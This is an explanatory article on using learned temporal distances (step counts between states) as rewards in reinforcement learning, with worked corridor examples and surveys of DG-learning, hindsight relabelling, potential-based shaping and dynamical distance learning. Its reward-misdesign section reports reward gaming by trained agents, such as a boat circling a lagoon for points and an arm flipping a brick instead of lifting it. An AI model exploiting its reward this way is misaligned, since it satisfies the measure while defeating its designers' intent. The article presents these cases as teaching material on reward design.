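# Learned temporal distances as rewards in reinforcement learning

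## Rewards, goals and travel time in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error, guided only by a number, the reward, that rates what it has just done. Someone has to supply this reward, which is hard for tasks such as turning a valve or reaching a distant room. One remedy is to use learned temporal distances. The temporal distance between two states is the number of time steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. An agent can learn to estimate this distance from records of its own past behaviour, which show what state it was in at each time step. The estimate can then serve as the reward, which is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal.

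The idea predates the neural networks that made it practical. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented an algorithm, based on step counts between states, for reaching goals that keep changing. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) used a single neural network for many goals. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) used a learned step count as a reward. They trained a robot hand to turn a valve from camera images, using ten choices by a person instead of a hand-written reward.

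### A corridor of seven cells

A U-shaped corridor of seven cells is enough to illustrate the definitions. The cells are numbered from 1 to 7, going down the left arm, across the bottom and up the right arm, with a wall between the arms. The agent moves one cell forward or back per time step. If it tries to move back from cell 1, it stays there. The goal is cell 7.

| Cell | Position | Straight-line distance to the goal | Steps to the goal |
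|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,2) | 2.00 | 6 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 2.24 | 5 |
| 3 | (0,0) | 2.83 | 4 |
| 4 | (1,0) | 2.24 | 3 |
| 5 | (2,0) | 2.00 | 2 |
| 6 | (2,1) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | (2,2) | 0.00 | 0 |

Cell 1 is 2 units from the goal in a straight line, but the walk takes 6 steps. Cell 3 is the farthest from the goal in a straight line, but an agent that has walked there from cell 1 has completed a third of the journey.

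The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, here simply its cell. An *action* is one of the moves open to it. A *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, possibly with some chance involved, and an *episode* is one run from a starting state to the goal or to a time limit. After every action the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on:

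G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent starts there and follows that policy. The *Q-function* gives the expected return if the agent starts in a state, takes a particular action, and then follows the policy.

Discounting already ties value to travel time. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. In the corridor, take γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 on entering cell 7 and 0 otherwise. Under the best policy, cell 6 then has value 1 and cell 1 has value 0.9⁵, about 0.59. If moves are deterministic, the number of steps to cell 7 can be calculated from a cell's value, and vice versa.

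### Why minus one per step is correct and unhelpful

A more direct way to reward speed is to give the agent −1 for every action it takes outside the goal and 0 once it is there. With no discounting (γ = 1), the best possible return from cell 1 is −6, and a single step in the wrong direction lowers the return to −8. Maximising the return is therefore the same as reaching the goal in the fewest steps.

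An untrained agent can learn little from this reward. Suppose the agent picks forward or back at random and each episode stops after ten steps. Starting from cell 1, it reaches the goal in about 9 episodes out of 100. The rest all have a return of exactly −10, whether the agent got as far as cell 6 or never left the left arm, so the returns don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A reward like this, which changes only when the agent reaches the goal, is called a *sparse reward*. Hartikainen and colleagues describe this same 0 or −1 reward as extremely hard to optimise, because it provides no gradient towards the solution until the agent has reached it.

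In a corridor, a random walker reaches the goal in 42 steps on average, but in larger worlds luck does not help. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a simple test. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states. DQN, a standard learner that trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function, solved the task only up to 13 bits. On longer rows, the agent sees many different states but never the target, so the failure does not come from a lack of variety in the states it explores.

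Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change in the task representation or the learner's starting estimates makes searching for a goal from scratch tractable, contrary to earlier work which had concluded that it often takes exponentially long. The −1 reward can have this effect in a table of values that all start at zero. Each action the agent tries acquires a negative estimate, so untried actions look better and the agent works through the corridor methodically. But this only steers the agent away from actions it has already tried and carries no information about where the goal is. The agent may still have to search most of the world before finding it, which is feasible in the seven-cell corridor but not in a world with a trillion cells.

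The usual remedy is a *shaped reward*, which also varies before the agent reaches the goal. For tasks with a goal state, the obvious choice is minus some distance to the goal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes spatial distances, which measure how alike two states are, from temporal ones. The third and fourth columns of the corridor table show one of each. The spatial distance is easy to compute, but it rises over the first two steps of the only route, so a reward based on it falls while the agent is doing the right thing. The temporal distance falls by one with every step of progress. It would make an excellent shaped reward, but using it requires knowing the step counts. One can count cells in a corridor, but nobody can write down the step counts for a robot hand seen through a camera, so the proposal is to learn them.

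### Kaelbling's distance to goal

Kaelbling started from the observation that much reinforcement learning concerned what she called goals of achievement: one situation at which the agent should arrive as soon as possible. For these she dropped the reward function altogether and named the goal explicitly. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper from the same year, sets out the method, DG-learning. The quantity to learn, written D here, is the expected number of steps to goal g for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It is 0 if s is already the goal. Otherwise

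D(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min D(s′, a′, g)

where T is the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum runs over the next actions a′. In words, the distance from here is one step plus the distance from wherever that step leads. The agent does not know T, so after each real move it shifts its estimate part of the way towards one plus the smallest estimate at the state where it landed. To act, it picks the action with the smallest D for the current goal.

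Training one estimate on another like this is called *bootstrapping*. Q-learning, the standard algorithm that DG-learning adapts, does the same with rewards, moving Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If every estimate in the corridor starts at zero and each round fully replaces all of them at once, correct values spread one cell per round. Cell 6 is correct after the first round, at one step, and cell 5 after the second, while cell 1 reaches its true value of 6 only after the sixth. Until then, its estimate is too low because it depends on other estimates that are too low.

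The alternative is *regression*, which means fitting a model to the number of steps that actually passed, counted after the episode ends. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats bootstrapping and regression, which it calls temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods, as the foundations of the field. Suppose the agent goes back and forth at the start and visits cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Its first visit to cell 1 came 8 steps before the goal and its second came 6 steps before it, so the regression estimate for cell 1 is their average, 7 steps. Regression is stable and simple because no estimate depends on another. But its estimate reflects how long this agent took, including the detour. Bootstrapping with the minimum would eliminate the detour and arrive at 6 after enough updates.

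That difference determines which data each method can use. *On-policy data* is experience collected by the current policy, while *off-policy data* can come from any source, such as an earlier version of the agent or a human demonstrator. Li's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains the terms as same-policy and different-policy. Once the agent has stopped dithering, the old episode overstates its travel time, so a regression that estimates the current agent's travel time needs new episodes. DG-learning and Q-learning can still use the old episode because their updates use the best next action, regardless of what the agent did. Hartikainen and colleagues chose regression despite its need for recent data because they found that bootstrapped methods struggled to learn meaningful distances from images.

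Kaelbling also noticed that a single move contains information about every goal. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 shows where that action leads, whether the agent is heading for cell 7 or cell 2, so she updated D for all goals after each move. The extra updates didn't help with the goal the agent was pursuing at the time, but they helped when the goal changed. With them, DG-learning learned to reach shifting goals from about a tenth of the data that Q-learning needed. She had no proof that the estimates converge, but conjectured that one similar to the proof for Q-learning exists.

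### One function for many goals

This required a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. The corridor needs 7 × 2 × 7 = 98 entries, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. To reduce this number, the companion paper's method stored exact distances only within neighbourhoods and routed longer trips through landmarks. In ten runs of 20,000 steps on a noisy grid world, it ran more than three times as fast as the original and learned more quickly at first, but settled on somewhat worse routes. It also still relied on a table, so it had no distances for states it had not stored.

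Schaul and colleagues replaced the table with a function V(s, g) that gives a value for a state and a goal, in the hope that similar goals would have similar values, just as similar states do. Their preferred network turns the state into one list of numbers and the goal into another, then combines the two with a simple operation such as a dot product. To train it, they first laid out known values in a grid, with one row per state and one column per goal, and factorised the grid to get a list for each state and each goal. They then trained the network to produce those lists. Training this way was about ten times faster than fitting the values directly.

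Their most informative experiment used a maze of four rooms. They trained the function on goals in three of the rooms, and an agent that followed its values could also reach goals in the fourth. The conditions were favourable, because they supplied the true values for the training goals, the function had already been trained on the fourth room's cells as states, and the same features described both goals and states. They offered two methods for learning from rewards alone. One learns a separate value function for each of a limited set of goals and fills the grid with the results; they used it on the video game Ms Pacman. The other bootstraps directly, training V(s, g) on its own estimate for the next state. They also noted that where every move is reversible, the value can be symmetric, V(s, g) = V(g, s), like a distance on a map. This is true of the corridor, but would not be if it had a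 one-way door.

A policy can also take the goal as an input. Such a *goal-conditioned policy* chooses an action based on both the current state and the goal, so one trained network can steer the agent toward cell 7 in one episode and cell 2 in the next.

### Learning from the goals an agent did reach

Training a goal-conditioned policy on the −1 reward is difficult because an agent early in training rarely reaches any goal assigned to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. They compare it to a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. If the corridor agent sets out for cell 7 and has only reached cell 4 when time runs out, the episode is a failure for goal 7 but a success, in three steps, for goal 4.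 *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) states the general principle that any trajectory is a successful demonstration for the goals it achieved.

The algorithm stores each move with the original goal and again with one or more substitute goals, recomputing the reward each time. The simplest version uses the final state of the episode as the only substitute. The learner must be off-policy, because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal. The moves are still valid evidence, since the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. With this change, DQN solved the bit-flipping task for up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. The same technique trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, using a reward that depended only on whether the object was at its target.

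Hartikainen and colleagues remark that the value function learned this way resembles a distance to the goal, as expected from a reward that counts steps. The method depends on a person choosing a compact description of the goal, such as the position of a box, which raw images don't provide. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried shaped rewards, but with relabelling these did worse than the plain success signal.

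## How hand-written rewards lead to unintended behaviour

To write a reward, a designer has to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into a number for every time step. Yu and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot, whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. A designer had to choose and weight these terms. Driving involves many more. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward fits what such people want. Much of the value of a drive also depends on how it ends, so designers are tempted to add rewards for intermediate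 steps.

### Straight-line distance as a reward

Even one sensible-looking hint can go wrong. Suppose the designer of the seven-cell corridor charges the agent, at every time step, the straight-line distance from its current cell to the goal. An agent that keeps pushing against the end wall stays in cell 1 and pays 2.00 per step. An agent that walks to the goal pays the distances of cells 1 to 6 in turn, and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are

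staying: 2.00 + 0.5 × 2.00 + 0.25 × 2.00 + … = 4.00

walking: 2.00 + 0.5 × 2.24 + 0.25 × 2.83 + 0.125 × 2.24 + 0.0625 × 2.00 + 0.03125 × 1.00 = 4.26

The best policy from cell 1 is therefore never to leave. An agent that starts in cell 2 does best to go back to cell 1 and stay there, which incurs a penalty of 4.24, compared with 4.52 for walking on. Because this behaviour is optimal under the reward, a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

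A higher discount factor gives more weight to the penalty-free steps at the goal. Above about 0.65, the best policy is to walk to cell 7 instead of staying. At 0.9, for example, the total discounted penalty is 20 for staying and 9.8 for walking. The agent still has to discover that walking is better. The nearest cell with a lower penalty than cell 1 is cell 6, five moves away, so an agent that has explored only the left arm has good evidence that it should stay by the wall.

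### The bicycle, the boat and the block

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they gave the agent a bonus for heading to the goal, with no penalty for heading the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting reward whenever it was heading towards the goal. They solved the task after changing the reward.

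The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote their account and reduce the problem to a short line of states. Every move gives a reward of −1, a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than any agent that reaches the goal.

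This can also happen when the reward was not written as a hint. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners, in which players are meant to finish a boat race quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling.

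Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raises that face without picking the brick up.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found evidence that such mistakes can get worse as agents become more capable. They built four environments in which the reward differed from a separate measure of the intended outcome, then varied the agent's network size, training time, precision of action and quality of observation. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward but did worse on the intended measure, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed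 instead of short journeys, larger networks learned to hold cars on the slip road so that motorway traffic could flow freely.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot make circling optimal when it was not optimal before. The designer picks a function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

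F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that the combined reward and the ordinary reward have the same optimal policies. This holds for any Φ, although in undiscounted tasks Φ must be zero at the end state.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, s₀. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

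On Klassen's line of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keep the bonus of 3 for a step forward but add a penalty of 3 for a step back. A round trip therefore gives no net shaping reward and still takes two moves. With discounting, the bonuses around a single loop may not sum to exactly zero, but the discounted total over the whole future is still −Φ(s₀) for every policy.

The corridor shows the difference this makes when the ordinary reward is −1 per step, the discount factor is 0.5, and Φ is the negative of the misleading straight-line distance. An agent that stays in cell 1 collects a bonus of 0.5 × (−2.00) + 2.00 = 1.00 at every step, which totals 2.00 after discounting. An agent that walks to the goal collects bonuses of 0.88, 0.82, 1.71, 1.24, 1.50 and 1.00, which also total 2.00 after discounting. Because the bonus totals are equal, only the ordinary rewards affect the comparison.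 After discounting, these total −2.00 for staying and −1.97 for walking, so walking is now the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, may make the agent's best policy worse on the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to such bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

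The guarantee covers only the best policy, though, and an agent may take a long time to find it. In the corridor example, the first two moves towards the goal earn bonuses of 0.88 and 0.82, less than the 1.00 for standing still, so the agent's early experience still favours staying at the wall. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the learner an initial guess at the Q-values, and a bad guess takes time to unlearn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but the results depended much less on how the designer scaled the reward terms.

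Someone therefore has to supply a good Φ. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, which is minus the temporal distance to the goal when the reward is −1 per step. Ng and colleagues used their knowledge of the map to approximate this function by hand in two versions of a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time. In the first, they roughly estimated the steps remaining by dividing the number of squares between the agent and the goal by 0.8. In the second, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based Φ on how many flags it already had.

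Someone also has to supply the ordinary reward, and the theorem guarantees that the bonuses won't change which behaviour is optimal, even if that reward is poor. If the designers of the boat-race agent had added potential-based bonuses to the game score, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race.

### How people design rewards

Designers often use riskier kinds of shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They were confident that 13 used shaped rewards, with hints such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each hint is bad advice in some situations, such as when a pedestrian near the kerb is behaving unpredictably and changing lanes is safest. They examined ten papers in detail, including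 eight of those 13. None of the eight separated its hints from its true reward or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy.

They then tested the rewards by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return.

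A second test measures how much risk a reward permits. For example, if a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, driving and staying parked are equally good when one trip in ten ends in a crash, and the reward favours driving for any car that crashes less often. Knox and colleagues converted this break-even rate for each of the nine rewards into kilometres per collision and compared the results with American accident statistics. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

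The reason for such leniency is that when the collision penalty is very high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never improves. The corridor agent in cell 1 has this problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or gradually raising the collision penalty to its true weight.

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This probably catches blatant loopholes, and Knox and colleagues found none in the driving papers. But it also fits the reward to one algorithm, one training time and the situations the designer observed. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) tested this concern with computational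 experiments and a controlled study of expert practitioners, and both showed rewards overfitting to the learning algorithm used to tune them. The experts also tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, whereas an agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. A small bonus that seems reasonable for a single visit to a harmless state can therefore lead an agent to return to that state repeatedly.

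A designer checks that a reward works in the training situations, but the agent later meets terrain that the designer never considered. To address this, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent infers which true objectives could have led someone to write that reward for those training situations, and acts cautiously where those objectives would reward it differently.

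More recently, researchers have tried to catch mistakes before training or to automate the revisions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) generalises the comparison of drives into a metric of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they want. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them.

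Reward design by trial and error can be automated. A language model writes several candidate rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. In one round on a button-pressing task, the policies trained on eight candidate rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

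Better scores did not reliably produce the intended behaviour. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the benchmark, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. These earned a comparable reward, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. In another simulation, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, both co-authors of the study, but few would dispute that the itch-scratching robot behaved badly.

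### When a success signal is enough

One way to avoid the trouble hints cause is to leave them out. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this so far. It trained a simulated robot arm on a standard assembly board with 20 tasks, such as threading nuts, meshing gears and plugging in connectors. The arm receives a reward of 1 when the part comes within a millimetre of its assembled position, and no reward for bringing it closer before then. A small penalty for large actions, fast joints and high torque encourages gentle movement but carries no information about progress. One policy learned all 20 tasks and succeeded in 98.2% of training episodes.

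A robot moving at random would almost never thread a nut, so the choice of starting states is crucial. Zhang and colleagues stored simulated starting states in which the part lay loose on the table, sat in the gripper, hovered near its destination or was already partly assembled. The equivalent in the corridor is to start some episodes in cell 6, where a random agent reaches the goal on its first move half the time. Once the agent has learned to reach the goal from cell 6, it can learn to reach it from cell 5, and so on back to cell 1.

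The training program decides which situations to practise from the agent's recent success rate p in each. It picks a situation with a probability proportional to

ε + √(p(1 − p))

where ε is a small constant that keeps every situation in play. The square root is 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time and 0 when it always fails. Most of the practice therefore goes to situations that the agent can sometimes solve, and these change as it improves.

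For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added two common shaping terms, one for keeping the gripper close to the part and one for aligning the part with its target orientation. They trained a separate policy for each combination of task and reward.

| Reward | One policy for all 20 tasks | Separate policy for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Success plus shaping | 17.8% | 78.3% |

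The shaping terms badly hurt the shared policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these terms favour different partial solutions for differently shaped parts, while the definition of success is the same for all of them. Another, simpler problem may be that an episode ends when the assembly is complete, so an agent can keep collecting the shaping reward by holding a part close to its target instead of finishing.

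Shaping compares more favourably with the plain success signal in the right-hand column, which shows the results for separate policies. The two rewards had similar averages there, but shaping helped a great deal on the hardest parts. The policy trained only on the smallest nut almost never succeeded with the plain success signal, but succeeded 45.0% of the time with shaping. Zhang and colleagues used the same shaping weights for every task, taken from an earlier system, so the comparison is little guide to what a carefully tuned or potential-based reward could achieve.

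With the success-only reward, running more simulations in parallel also raised performance in a separate evaluation, from 38.6% with about a thousand to 97.4% with 256,000. With 256,000 simulations, performance was only 84.3% when the program chose starting situations uniformly. Other policies learned to assemble up to ten parts in one episode, in any order, and received a reward only when all the parts were in place. The ten-part policy succeeded 84% of the time. In one episode it moved a connector within reach, assembled a rod, and then came back to insert the connector.

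This approach needs a simulator accurate enough to train in and fast enough to run tens of thousands of copies at once. Training the main policy took 410 hours of GPU time. The approach also needs a way to reset the simulation to any stored state and an exact test of success, which is easy when the simulator tracks the position of every part. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested the policies only in simulation, not on a physical board. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to get round the shortage of suitable simulators by building them from real scenes, training there and transferring the result back to the robot.

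Until such a simulator exists for a task, the robot has to practise on its own hardware. A camera image does not show whether a part is within a millimetre of its target, and someone would have to set up each half-finished assembly by hand, thousands of times. The robot still needs a reward that indicates whether it is getting closer to its goal.

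## Estimating the number of steps between two states

Dynamical distance learning (DDL), a method by Hartikainen and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict the number of steps between two states. The network learns from many pairs of states in the robot's own log, which no one has to label. For example, if one camera image comes from step 40 of an episode and another from step 55, the robot took 15 steps to get from the first state to the second.

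### Definition and loss

The *dynamical distance* from state s to state s′ is the expected number of steps that a policy π took to get from s to s′, given that it visited both in that order in one episode:

d(s, s′) = E[ j − i | sᵢ = s, sⱼ = s′, j ≥ i ]

Here sᵢ is the state at time step i, and the average is over episodes of π. The full definition also includes a discount factor and can weight some steps more than others, for example to penalize effort. The experiments give every step a weight of 1 and use no discounting, so the definition reduces to the number of steps.

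To train the network, the program picks a random time step i from an episode of T steps, then a random later step j, and compares the network's prediction with the actual gap. The loss is half the expected squared error:

L = ½ E[ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))² ]

The prediction that minimises the squared error is the mean of the observed step counts. Suppose the corridor agent makes two trips from cell 4 to cell 7. It walks straight there in 3 steps on one trip, but takes 5 on the other because it steps back once from cell 6 to cell 5. Predicting 4 gives a loss of ½ × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.5, while predicting 3 or 5 gives a loss of ½ × (0 + 4)/2 = 1, so the network learns a distance of 4. Once the agent stops turning back and the old trips drop out of the data, every trip takes 3 steps and the estimate falls to 3.

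A single episode provides a lot of training data. An episode on the valve task lasts 200 steps and contains about 20,000 pairs of time steps, each with its own label.

### The training loop

DDL alternates between measuring the current policy and improving it. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its policy for one episode and stores the result.
2. The program samples pairs from recent episodes and adjusts the distance network to reduce the loss.
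3. A person or an automatic rule picks a goal from the states the agent has recently visited.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, using minus the predicted distance to the goal as the reward.

Only the distance network depends on recent data. Hartikainen and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and report that collecting fresh data for the distances did not slow learning.

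Some tasks needed more recent data than others. The pool of samples for training the distance held 10,000 time steps for a simulated four-legged robot, 16,000 for two other walking robots, and 100,000 for pole balancing and the valve. That is ten full-length episodes for the four-legged robot and about 500 for the valve. The valve's 500 episodes took roughly four hours of practice in an eight-hour training run, so its distance was an average over many successive policies and was only loosely "on-policy".

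The distance networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units when the state was a short list of numbers, such as joint angles. For camera images, Hartikainen and colleagues put four convolutional layers in front of these. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 numbers per state. They updated the network once for every 16 or 64 steps the agent took in its environment.

In a later variant, *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) divides the possible distances into bins and trains the network to predict the correct bin, on the grounds that this is easier and more accurate than predicting an exact number.

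### A check in an S-shaped maze

To see whether regression recovers the true distances, Hartikainen and colleagues trained a simulated point robot in an S-shaped maze. They compared a map of every location's predicted distance to one goal with a map of the true distances, and the two looked alike. The predicted distances follow the corridors around the walls, so a spot just across a wall from the goal is correctly predicted to be far away.

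This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The network received the robot's x and y coordinates instead of images, and the comparison was made by eye, with no numerical error reported. Each episode also began at a random location, so the data covered the whole maze, an advantage that a robot hand lacks if it always starts from about the same position.

### Biases in the estimate

Estimates learned from finite episodes can be too low because they leave out trips that run past the end of an episode. Suppose an agent with 6 steps left in its episode needs either 3 or 9 steps to reach some state, with equal chance. The true average is 6, but the 9-step trips never become training pairs, so the estimate is 3. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but did not find it a major limitation, because it shrinks for shorter distances. Episode length also limits the labels, since no pair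 from a 200-step episode can be more than 200 steps apart.

The loss can also lead to overestimates when an agent stays in a state after reaching it. If the corridor agent walks from cell 4 to cell 7 in 3 steps and stays there for the remaining 4 steps of the episode, cell 7 appears at five time steps. The labels for the pair are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5. Counting only up to the first arrival would give 3.

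Many pairs of states have no label. For example, an agent that always walks from cell 1 to cell 7 collects plenty of data on the trip from 4 to 7 but none on the trip from 7 to 4. The network still outputs an estimate for the return trip, but nothing in the loss corrects it if it is wrong. Hartikainen and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing goals only from states in the recent data.

*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) describes two obstacles to adding examples of unreachable goals to the training data. The agent can't establish that a state is unreachable, no matter how many episodes it runs, because it might have reached that state in the next one. Also, the correct label for an unreachable state is infinity, which a regression cannot fit.

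A more serious problem is that the average includes only trajectories that visited both states, so the distance ignores the risk of never reaching the goal. In Akella's example, an agent can choose between a gamble, which reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise traps the agent forever, and a safe route that always takes two steps. The regression gives a distance of 1 for the gamble and 2 for the safe route, whatever the value of p, because every successful gamble took one step. If the gamble succeeds one time in ten, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return is about −90 for the gamble and −2 for the safe route. An agent that chose the smaller distance would gamble, which is one reason why DDL uses the distance as a reward and leaves the choice of action to a separate algorithm.

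Akella attributes the optimism to a hidden assumption that the agent always reaches the goal. Regressing on step counts makes this assumption because, in the limit, it is equivalent to predicting a probability for each possible arrival time, forcing these probabilities to add up to one, and taking the average. Akella instead estimates a separate probability of being at the goal after each number of steps and allows the total of these probabilities to be less than one. On a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, an agent trained this way succeeded on all of them, while one that treated regressed distances as a Q-function failed on almost all. This is evidence against using the distances directly to choose actions, but it doesn't test DDL, which uses the distance only as a reward.

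Dropping the failures also means that dynamical distances need not obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule that the distance between two states is never greater than the total distance through a third. Akella proves this with an example in which the agent has no control over where it moves. From the start, the agent moves to either state A or state B. From A, it moves either to the goal or into a trap. From B, it always reaches the goal, arriving three steps after the start. If the odds are even at each fork, then out of four typical episodes, one reaches the goal through A in 2 steps, two reach it through B in 3 steps, and one ends in the trap. The distance from the start to the goal is the average over the three episodes that reach it, (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.67. But the distance from the start to A is 1 and the distance from A to the goal is 1, so the total through A is only 2, which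 violates the triangle inequality.

Optimal temporal distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, and later methods build it into the network. A dynamical distance counts the steps the current policy takes, including detours, so it can be much longer than the shortest route. More data from the same policy would not lower it, because the distance gets shorter only when the policy improves.

### Other methods from 2018 and 2019

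*Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) and *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) used learned temporal distances to train goal-conditioned policies. *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation* (Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2018) and *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) used them to build maps of the environment.

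| Work | Prediction | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartikainen and colleagues | Average steps from one state to another | Regression on recent episodes | Reward for a separate algorithm |
| Venkattaramanujam and colleagues | Half the average round trip | Regression on first arrivals | Deciding whether the agent has reached its goal |
| Savinov and colleagues | Whether two images are close in time | Classification on a random agent's walks | Shortcuts and waypoints on a map |
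| Eysenbach and colleagues | Fewest steps | Q-learning with −1 per step | Lengths of the links on a map |
| Florensa and colleagues | Fewest steps | Q-learning with hindsight relabelling | Q-function of a goal-conditioned policy |

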